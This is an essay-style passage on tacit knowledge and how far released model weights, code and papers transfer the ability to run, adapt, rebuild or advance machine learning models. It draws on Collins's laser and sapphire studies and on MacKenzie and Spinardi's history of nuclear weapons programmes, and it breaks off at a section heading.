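# Tacit knowledge in machine learning engineering, and what released weights, code and papers can and cannot transfer

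## What is released with a model, and what tacit knowledge means

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people hold in their skill and judgement and have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has written down in words, symbols or code, so that others can store and copy it without meeting the writer. Philosophers and sociologists of science drew this distinction long before anyone trained a language model. When a laboratory publishes a model, other people receive the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), usually a technical report, and perhaps the code or the data. The distinction matters here because people disagree about whether a release also gives others the ability to do what the original team can do. The answer depends on what the release contained and which ability is meant.

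### What a release contains

AI releases described as "open" vary widely in what they include. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observed that open-sourcing in AI typically means publishing a model's weights and its architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in calculations. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more, including a data recipe. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this recipe.

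Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025, is at the other end. Ai2 has newer models, including the five small ones in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026), but Olmo 3 is a good example because it is still among the best documented. The technical report, *Olmo 3* by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), opens with links to almost everything a developer could publish.

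Ai2 released Olmo 3 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It published copies saved partway through training as well as the finished models. A weights file holds everything the model itself contributes to an answer, but it does not record the text that shaped the numbers or the settings that the engineers tried and dropped.

The code for running a model loads those numbers and does the arithmetic that turns a prompt into a reply. According to Ai2's launch page, *Olmo 3*, the models run on anything from a laptop to a research cluster. It is harder to serve a model, which means running it for many users at acceptable speed, cost and quality, and an operator can make subtle mistakes without noticing. For this reason, Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, published six tests. A hosting company that passes all six, including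 a full software-engineering benchmark, earns certification, according to the blog AI Beat (2026).

Ai2 released one code base for pretraining (the long first training on large amounts of text), another for post-training (the later training that shapes behaviour and reasoning), and further programs for cleaning data and scoring results. Such code embodies a good deal of engineering skill. Ai2's pretraining program, for example, has a string of optimisations that let it use about 41% of its chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity when training the 32-billion-parameter model. Someone with similar hardware can get much of that speed without understanding the optimisations. Users still need their own cluster, and the code rarely includes the reasons for its settings.

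Some releases also include the training data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments, followed by 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material and then a set of long documents. Ai2 published these mixes and the larger pools from which it drew them, so outsiders can see what the team left out as well as what it used. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models, goes further and includes the order in which the data was used in training and 386 saved states from which anyone can resume a run.

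The paper contains the recipe, the results and, in this case, an unusually candid account of the cost. It took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips to go from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The total includes restarts after crashes, a sweep over four learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights), and at least a day lost to instability in the final stage. It excludes the research. Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the 56 days cover only the quick application of that working recipe to the large model.

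Finally, training logs record measurements taken during a run, mainly how the model's error changed over time. A reader can find when something went wrong, but the log usually doesn't include an engineer's reasons for suspecting the data before the hardware, or for letting a run continue another day when the error curve looked bad.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19, and none of them met the criteria for training code, for data that others could replicate, or for a breakdown of the data by subject area. The 14 more fully open releases averaged 16.07, though part of that gap comes from the method, because access to code and data determined both the grouping and some of the points. Olmo 3 scored 17. It lost points for, among other things, the compute used in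 final training, because the figures given above are too incomplete to meet that criterion. Disclosure does not reliably improve over time, since scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

### From Polanyi to Collins

Even if a release met every item on such a checklist, a competent stranger might still be unable to do what the team did. The idea behind this concern goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his starting point, that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot explain how.

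The slogan could mean that people cannot put the knowledge into words at present, or that nobody ever could. Later definitions kept both readings. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists who studied nuclear weapons, used "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Carrigan, 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). The sociologist Harry Collins, who had earlier followed physicists as they tried to copy a laser, emphasized how the knowledge is passed on. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, pass on in formulas, diagrams or instructions.

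Ten years later, in the book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins split the idea into three kinds. The weakest is relational tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins called it tacit "for no deep reason", because the holder is keeping a secret or does not realise that the other person needs telling. Anyone who holds it could explain it, at least a bit at a time.

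Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Cyclists, for example, can balance without being able to describe how. Polanyi wrote down a formula relating the rider's lean, speed and turning circle. No human can ride by following it, but a fast enough robot might. Collins therefore thinks science can in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit, even if the words are useless to a learner.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working there. Collins's example is the master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what other people accept. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, give the further example of judging which scientists are skilled and trustworthy. This judgement matters most when results conflict. Collins sees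 no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit through small steps from present knowledge.

Somatic skill probably counts for little in machine learning, which doesn't require delicate manual work like suspending a crystal from a thread. The dispute is mostly about the other two kinds of tacit knowledge. It is hard to settle by asking the people involved because, as Collins points out, the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone trying to learn them.

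*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins blurs what a person knows with what a process happens to involve. Some laser builders succeeded by copying a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. If nobody knew that, it is unclear in what sense it was knowledge. A default setting that everyone copies from an older training script may be another example. The broader term "know-how" avoids this problem because it covers all the practical ability needed to get a result, whether that ability is tacit, merely unwritten or deliberately kept back.

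Collins counts building a machine that performs a task as one way of making knowledge explicit. By that standard, a weights file makes explicit how to answer prompts, even though no person ever wrote the method down. It does not make explicit how to build the model, unless the model is itself good at machine learning engineering.

### Withheld, unwritten, unwritable

A reader who finds a gap in a paper will want to know why it is there, because the reason determines what would fill it.

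Sometimes the developer withheld the information. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, builds on open-weight models whose developers do not reveal the pretraining data. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a method improved the model's reasoning or whether the data already contained the test questions. Similarly, the public materials of the research project *Physics of Language Models* (2026) include recipes and evaluation results for 48 models but not their weights, because only a different set of 16 models had clearance for release. Whoever holds the withheld material can decide to release it. Otherwise, outsiders must pay to make their own, which for those 48 models means training them again.

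Other things go unwritten because nobody thought to write them. Collins found an example among physicists measuring how long sapphire crystals vibrate. A group in Glasgow pumped air out of its apparatus for two and a half hours before each trial. A visitor from Moscow pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum, since most trials were only exploratory. No one would put that in a journal article. In machine learning, a team may clean its data exactly as it did for the previous model and never mention it, so readers can't tell whether the older description still applies. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still hold. This would take only one sentence, but someone has to notice that it is missing, often through a question from an outsider or an afternoon spent watching the team work.

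The hardest gaps to fill involve knowledge that nobody can write down. To build their tests for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models and used an algorithm to group benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. They chose by hand when to stop grouping, aiming to balance the number of groups against their fineness, and moved a few tasks themselves. Anyone can copy the resulting groups, but someone with a different set of benchmarks would have to judge that balance again. The report gives no rule for doing so, and there may not be one. People can develop this judgement through practice, preferably beside others whose judgement is already good, or use a tool that removes the need for it.

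Plain ignorance is easily mistaken for this last case. The same report says that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is undeveloped, so the team had to run many experiments to find good settings for each new base model. Nobody at Ai2 knew a rule for choosing the settings but failed to express it. More experiments or better science would help with this problem, while an apprenticeship would teach only the habit of searching well.

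All of these gaps look the same from outside. Islam and Zaman warn that a zero in their audit does not show that a developer hid anything, or even that the undocumented practice did not take place. The difference still matters, because a disclosure law cannot make people share judgement they are unable to put into words, and hiring a rival's engineer is needlessly expensive if one more line in an appendix would have supplied the same information.

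### Running, adapting, rebuilding, advancing

People who ask whether a release "transfers the capability" may have any of four things in mind.

Running a model means using it as it is, while adapting it means changing it for a purpose. When Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* noted that other organisations would be able to host it (running) and modify it (adapting) themselves. Adaptation has become much easier as companies package it. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* advertises training on that model as "a one-line change", using a method that trains a small add-on. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it covers only the mechanics. The customer must still decide what to teach the model and judge whether the training worked. Collins lists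 such turnkey packaging among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. The skill remains with the people Fireworks employs.

Rebuilding a model means making an equivalent one from scratch, and the weights alone are of little use for that. A full release is more useful. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, states that outsiders can retrace every stage from the released artifacts. This claim is about whether the materials are complete. A particular group would have to attempt the work to find out whether it could handle the crashes and finish on its own cluster.

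Advancing means making a better model. Three weeks after launching Olmo 3, Ai2 published an improved version, made by continuing the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. It gained more than 20 points on one test of instruction-following. Ai2 had already published the data and code, so in principle another team might have done this first. Ai2's doing it first proves little, since it also had the chips and a head start. The team treats rebuilding and advancing as different achievements. In its post *Olmo 3* in the newsletter Interconnects, it insists that open models must compete with current ones and not merely replicate those of 6 to 12 months earlier.

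Success at one of these levels doesn't show that a group can succeed at the next, because each level requires abilities that the previous one doesn't. A company can serve Kimi to a million customers without employing anyone who could pretrain a small model. A group that adapts models expertly may never have had to rescue a training run in its fifth week. Following a complete recipe doesn't show that a group can build a better model, which requires choices that nobody has made yet and that no document covers.

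There are three competing views, and they tend to rest on evidence from different levels. The first is that model-building skill stays with the original teams, and that files and documents pass on too little of it for others to match them. The second is that released weights carry the capability, so anyone who has the files needs little of the makers' skill. The third is that the know-how matters but spreads to competitors within months.

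## How physicists learned to build a new laser

Perhaps the best-known evidence that documents may not be enough comes from physics laboratories in the early 1970s. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British physicists learned to build a laser that a Canadian laboratory had invented, and found nobody who had built one from written sources alone. According to Fetz and Collins (2018), in *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, he had been thinking of the physicists as people learning a language, and had never heard the term "tacit knowledge" until a referee suggested it.

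### Seven laboratories and one laser

A gas laser needs an electric discharge that energises the gas evenly. Raising the gas pressure gives more power, but at high pressure the current tends to jump across in an arc instead of spreading out. Many laboratories worked on this problem in the late 1960s. In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere. The design used pulses too short for an arc to build up, and sent them across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. It was called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, soon shortened to TEA laser. Origin had been running one since early 1968, but military classification kept the work secret for two years.

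The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and most of that went on mirrors and on instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A later design, the double discharge laser, used a small first discharge to prepare the gas for the main pulse. It could take several weeks to build because some of its parts needed complex machining. Lack of money or heavy equipment therefore doesn't explain the trouble people had.

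In the summer of 1971, some months before anyone could buy a TEA laser, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. They were a government defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon, one other government laboratory and five university departments. He found them by asking at each place who else was doing this work. To check for others, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire identified three of the seven laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one, and none of these checks found a laboratory he had missed.

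He interviewed the physicists at length and toured their laboratories, and later did interviews at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. The lasers differed visibly, so he could use the differences to probe what each group had learned from whom. Whether a laser worked was also a clear test of whether the skill had passed on. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

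Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources, including preprints and internal reports, and none of those Collins spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories that did succeed had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories, four involved the long-term movement of a person, such as a visiting fellow or a student on placement. The other eight relied on shorter contact, often a visit, a failed attempt, more calls and another visit.

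A physicist who called for help had to reach someone who had built the laser. Two respondents described failing to learn from an informant who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Access to people who had built one depended partly on luck and friendship. One link in North America formed because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. The only link that began with an unsolicited letter looked fragile until students went to work at the other laboratory.

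### Details nobody thought to mention

Collins's most quoted example is about the length of a wire. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be, so a builder working from one would naturally stand the laser's large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change in current) was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because they had seen one there.

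Even stating the rule did not always help. Collins later worked alongside a physicist, Bob Harrison, who knew before he started that the leads had to be short. Harrison made leads that he considered short, but the laser would not work. He eventually mounted the capacitors upside down in a steel frame to bring their terminals close enough. When physicists came to understand this part of the laser as electronics, they could replace "short" with "8 inches or less".

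The owner of a working laser could be just as unaware of what made it work. A spokesman at Origin told Collins about another laboratory's laser whose success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. The spokesman noticed this only because of his previous experience.

The learners received more precise instructions for the electrodes than they needed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape, known as a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. A laboratory that tried to follow this could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were correct as far as anyone knew, but they did not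 show how far a builder could depart from them.

Nobody understood the double discharge laser well. One of its developers told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another respondent said that laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five. One British group, which entered the field too late for the sample, built what they thought was an exact copy of a successful laser. It failed, they could not explain why, and they gave up. These lasers were so unreliable that the original builders might also have failed on some of the days the group tried.

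### Measuring how long sapphire rings

Collins later found a similar pattern when he studied how physicists measured the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. The higher a material's Q, the longer it rings after being struck. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors because they would add less noise. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to match this, but according to Collins, nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

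The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating with an electric field, and use a laser to watch the vibration die away. In a good crystal, the vibration takes about 20 minutes to decay enough for a measurement. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp above it or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 suspensions with it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and reported that the piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another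 piece. After the group spent 90 hours at the apparatus in a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million, and they got a similar result with an American crystal. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins used the case to list five kinds of knowledge that may fail to pass between laboratories until people visit:

1. Concealed knowledge, which the experimenters keep to themselves or the journal has no space to print.
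2. Mismatched salience, where the experimenter does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask.
3. Ostensive knowledge, which people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, but not by words or pictures.
4. Unrecognised knowledge, where the experimenter does something that matters without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit.
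5. Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's own language, which people learn by unconscious imitation.

Collins thought the fifth kind played no real part in the sapphire case, because both groups were physicists who shared a broad scientific language. The other four often overlapped. The Glasgow group, for example, had hung its crystals on threads about as long as those planned for the full-size detectors. Checkhov used the shortest thread he could, to make it less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues already contained a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing that wasn't meant to show a particular length.

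The same book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. It did not specify how much, and Collins doubts that there is a vocabulary for describing the right amount. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. One experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band a greased thread left behind. Checkhov also had a quicker method of greasing the thread, running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried this and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebook recorded whose grease was on which thread.

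They said that, most of all, they had learned patience. Before the visits, they would accept a value as the crystal's true Q if several runs in a morning agreed. Checkhov would keep measuring for days, making tiny changes to the set-up, before he believed a value. For readers who cannot arrange a visit, Collins proposes that a paper state how long the first success took and how many attempts a success now needs. Ai2's account of the restarts and lost days in training Olmo 3 comes close to this.

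The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to continue. Within days, they were convinced that the Russian results were genuine because the Russians worked so carefully, although they had never seen a high reading. They kept believing this through months of failure, when they might otherwise have reasonably concluded that the Moscow group had made a mistake or had unusual crystals.

### Secrecy, rivalry and ignorance

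Many of the laser physicists were holding information back, so tacit knowledge does not explain all these failures. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that you have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Nearly everyone first told him that visitors could look around whenever they wanted, but when he pressed them on technical points, some admitted that they answered a visitor's questions and volunteered nothing else. This is an effective way to withhold information because a visitor seldom knows which questions to ask. One physicist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Another said that on one visit his hosts showed him roughly what their apparatus looked like, but not how they had managed to damage mirrors with it.

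Rivalry also kept the British laboratories apart. Most of them avoided each other and dealt with Grimbledon, which was so far ahead that it had little to fear from helping. Some did not know that the others were working on the same problem, and still made no contact after Collins told them. One laboratory did not follow up even when he told it about usable progress at another. He estimated that the laboratory defeated by its electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by collaborating. It needed to know that rough filing would do, which another British group could have told it in one sentence.

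Collins classes such secrets as relational tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on this category because it shows ambiguities in the line between tacit and explicit knowledge. These ambiguities make it harder to predict whether a skill will spread, because a secret can leak but judging the right amount of grease takes practice.

But secrecy does not explain everything. The people who built the first successful leads and transformers did not know these parts were important, so they could not have been hiding it. Collins also reports that learners missed crucial elements even when they examined a laser closely and their hosts concealed nothing. Origin and another laboratory sold rights to two Canadian firms and gave them continuing consultancy as well as engineers' drawings. The laboratories had a commercial interest in the firms' success, so they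 presumably did not think the drawings were enough.

In several of these cases the physicists did not know how the laser worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* describes a scientist who had built one working TEA laser but found it surprisingly difficult to build a second. Secrecy can hardly explain his difficulty, and neither can a lack of contact with a successful builder, since he was one himself. Better theory would help someone in his position more than a visit to another builder would. Such theory can supply rules like the 8-inch rule for the leads.

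Nobody succeeded from written sources alone, partly because few people relied on them for long. A physicist who could telephone a successful builder had little reason to keep struggling with a journal article. Success after a visit also doesn't show that the visitor picked up something tacit, because people exchange plain information when they meet, as Collins accepts in his later book. His sapphire study is stronger on this point than his laser study, because he watched some of the work in Glasgow and could describe what the visitor had changed. Schmidt (2012), in *The Trouble with ‘Tacit Knowledge’*, argues that sorting knowledge into kinds distracts researchers from studying how people teach one another at work.

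The quality of the written sources also matters, because if people fail with instructions that were never meant to work, we learn little about whether good instructions could. In Physics Today, Collins remembers "very good information in the journals" about how to build the laser. But his 1974 paper describes at least the early articles as claims to priority "and little else", and some respondents thought those articles would have misled a builder more than they helped.

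A better test arose while Collins was finishing the paper. An article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* explained how to build a double discharge laser in what he called most unusual detail, with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a machining tool. An American university laboratory decided to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have an outside firm do the machining. Collins did not yet know whether it would succeed, and because of the call, its result could not show whether the article alone was sufficient. In a later summary, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, he states that scientists who used only published papers failed, even when the papers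 included machining instructions and part numbers. That considerably strengthens the case that papers alone were not enough, though the summary does not give the number of attempts or how long people persisted.

Some groups nearly succeeded independently, so contact with the original team may save a capable laboratory time without being indispensable. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser, although the simpler first design seems not to have occurred to them. But Collins says that all the laboratories he studied, apart from Origin, learned to build working lasers through contact, so Grimbledon may not have reinvented the laser entirely on its own. In the sapphire case, an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had replicated the Russian results independently, using a tungsten wire. How much time contact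 saves depends on what the laboratory already knows, and the sapphire groups had been trying for years.

### What would have to be true of machine learning

Collins thought the TEA laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the physicists had not learned the relevant skills in their training. His finding would apply to machine learning only if several other things were also true.

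One British laboratory that had tried and failed to build a TEA laser bought a finished one instead. It then had a working laser but still did not know how to make one. Someone who downloads a model's weights is in a similar position, except that copying the file costs almost nothing. Nothing in Collins's two studies suggests that this person will struggle to run the model. His finding applies to rebuilding or advancing the model, and to adapting it only so far as that needs skills the makers have and the user lacks.

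For the laser finding to apply, the released artifacts would also have to leave out something important. This is plausible when a developer publishes only weights and a short report, which may resemble the early laser articles, but less obvious when the release includes full training code. A training script has to specify every setting it uses, including settings whose importance nobody has noticed, whereas a circuit diagram leaves out the length of the wire. Anyone who runs the script copies all of its settings, just as visitors copied the short lead. With such a release, the missing skill would have to be something else, such as adjusting the recipe to a different cluster or deciding what to do when a run goes wrong.

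For the comparison with machine learning to hold, trial and error would have to be a poor substitute for contact with experienced people. The Glasgow physicists could try 20 suspensions in three weeks, and even they needed help. Few groups could afford to repeat Ai2's 56-day run for Olmo 3 that many times, so an experienced adviser who can rule out half the options is very valuable. But machine learning teams do most of their experimenting on small models. If the results reliably hold at larger sizes, outsiders can learn much of what the original team knows through experiments they can afford.

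Physicists agreed on what a working TEA laser was, so they could tell whether they had built one. When Collins turned to early gravitational-wave detectors, he found that physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything, so he could not tell who had the skill. He called this problem the experimenters' regress. Physicists know that an experiment was competent if it gave the right result, but the experiment was meant to establish what the right result is. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between this idea and Collins's treatment of tacit knowledge, which is more realist. The difficulty also arises in psychology. *Replication after Collins* (2025), an ethnography of psychologists who repeat earlier studies, describes how they have to consider what should count as the same experiment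 and the same result.

Machine learning falls somewhere between the laser and the detector. Benchmarks provide a shared measure, but a badly trained model still answers questions, only less well, and its builders may not realise that a better recipe would have done more with the same data. Mistakes can also make a model score too high, as when it has seen the test questions in training, whereas nearly every fault in the sapphire experiment lowered the reading. A group could therefore believe that it had rebuilt a model when it had not. This could hardly happen with a laser, because a failure to lase is obvious.

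Finally, skill would stay with the original teams only if outsiders had little contact with people who had already done the work. Skill did spread from the successful laser laboratories, though unreliably, through visits, telephone calls and changes of job. If machine learning engineers often move between companies or talk to their counterparts elsewhere, Collins's finding suggests that their skill will spread too.

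## Nuclear weapons and the idea of uninvention

Nuclear weapons designers mostly could not telephone or visit one another as the laser physicists could, because governments classified their work and tried to keep them from joining other countries' programmes. Several states built the bomb anyway, some starting from documents that a spy or an ally had supplied. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied how they did it and concluded that the world could one day lose the ability to make these weapons. They called this uninvention, which happens when the people who could make a technology are gone and have left no successors.

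Most experts assumed that nuclear weapons could not be uninvented. One group of prominent American scholars compared them to the discovery of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But they argued, in the version of their article that appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that skill decays when nobody practises it. If bomb-making depends on skill, then after a halt of perhaps two generations, engineers would have to repeat much of the original trial and error, even if they had the old drawings and some old warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi took no position on whether such a halt was likely or desirable. To show that the skill was necessary, they looked for evidence in the wartime project, interviews with designers and the history of later programmes.

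### The job that looked easy

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already understood the nuclear physics well enough for Robert Serber to explain the idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. Some thought little remained to be done. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought making a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first building plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants, and five secretaries.

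Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from practical work the physicists had underestimated. They had expected to buy some hardware from the military but found that nobody made anything suitable. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, and they had to abandon one of their planned designs. The alternative depended on a branch of physics that few of them knew, and they relied on the intuition of a British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor. They even hired an entomologist, who was used to handling small samples. The laboratory had begun as something like a university physics department and became a large organisation in which each group had a narrow task.

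This history shows that the published physics was not enough, but the missing knowledge may not have been tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the physicists may have lacked written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. The surprise about plutonium was a fact nobody had known, and once someone had measured it, it could be explained in a sentence.

### When to believe the computer

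By the late 1980s, American designers had written down far more of what they knew. Their computer models of an explosion contained between 100,000 and a million lines of code. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff, mainly from Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, and asked only about unclassified matters. The designers insisted that the models did not replace judgement. One said that they accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of a test explosion came within 25% of it. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests were meant to check the physics and the models rather than to try out a weapon.

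A designer therefore had to know which parts of a program to trust. The interviewees thought a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty, and another at about seventy. One designer tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook but found he could not, because it was "too dynamic". Judgement was also collective, since senior colleagues reviewed every proposal and rejected most.

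The factories depended on judgement as well. Parts sometimes got nicked or scratched, and it would have cost too much to discard or fully test every damaged part. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to decide whether a particular defect mattered. According to one insider, the documentation had never been exact enough to replicate a weapon from, and production workers learned to fill the gaps.

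The designers had a motive to exaggerate the role of judgement. Some of this testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are under threat tend to think their skills irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. More seriously, nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. One source said that much of the physics of simpler weapons was "quite forgiving". The interviews are therefore better evidence about advancing the technology than about rebuilding its earliest version.

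### Five states and a borrowed design

According to the chronology that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled, none of the later nuclear weapons programmes took much less time than the American one to build a bomb. If documents contained most of what a bomb-maker needs, a state with a good description of a working bomb should have been much faster.

| Programme | Start | First test | Help with the design |
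|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None from an earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Veterans of Los Alamos and their manual |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Fragments of Soviet data |

The Soviet case comes closest to testing what documents alone can transfer. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton's team had begun its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his colleagues still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.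 Some of this work may have been prudent checking of stolen papers, but the team also struggled with manufacturing and had to bring in experienced engineers to run it.

Britain had people who had worked on the American bomb, as well as documents. Members of its wartime mission to Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, with much help from Fuchs, who remembered the work very well because he had spied on it. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them had worked on every part, and they often did not know how the Americans had made a particular component. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for all of Britain's atomic work, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The team very much wanted to build something known to work, but safety concerns led it to depart from the American design. Shortages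 explain part of the delay, because Britain had less to spend on nuclear material and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

The Chinese received Soviet training and equipment, but remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the advisers left in 1960, the Chinese recovered useful data from documents the advisers had shredded. China gave Pakistan more help, according to American officials, who said it provided the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. Pakistan still took several years to master the design.

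Livermore is a useful but limited comparison. Its founders did not have to produce their own nuclear material and could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had no successful test until 1955. These failures are poor evidence that documents are inadequate for making a copy, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

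The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their uninvention thesis, under which newcomers without contact should have failed more often. Their case rests instead on the years of effort before each success. Those years are hard to interpret because the states had to produce nuclear material while they designed the bomb. Nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken, so MacKenzie and Spinardi give no figure for it.

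Iraq tried to buy much of what earlier programmes had needed to make. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries. It still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. One assessment attributed this to a lack of skilled personnel. Israel had also bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, which forced the programme onto a harder route. Analysts disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. The case suggests that buying equipment does not remove the need for skill, but it cannot show how much of the delay was due to a lack of skill.

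### Why a second invention would be easier

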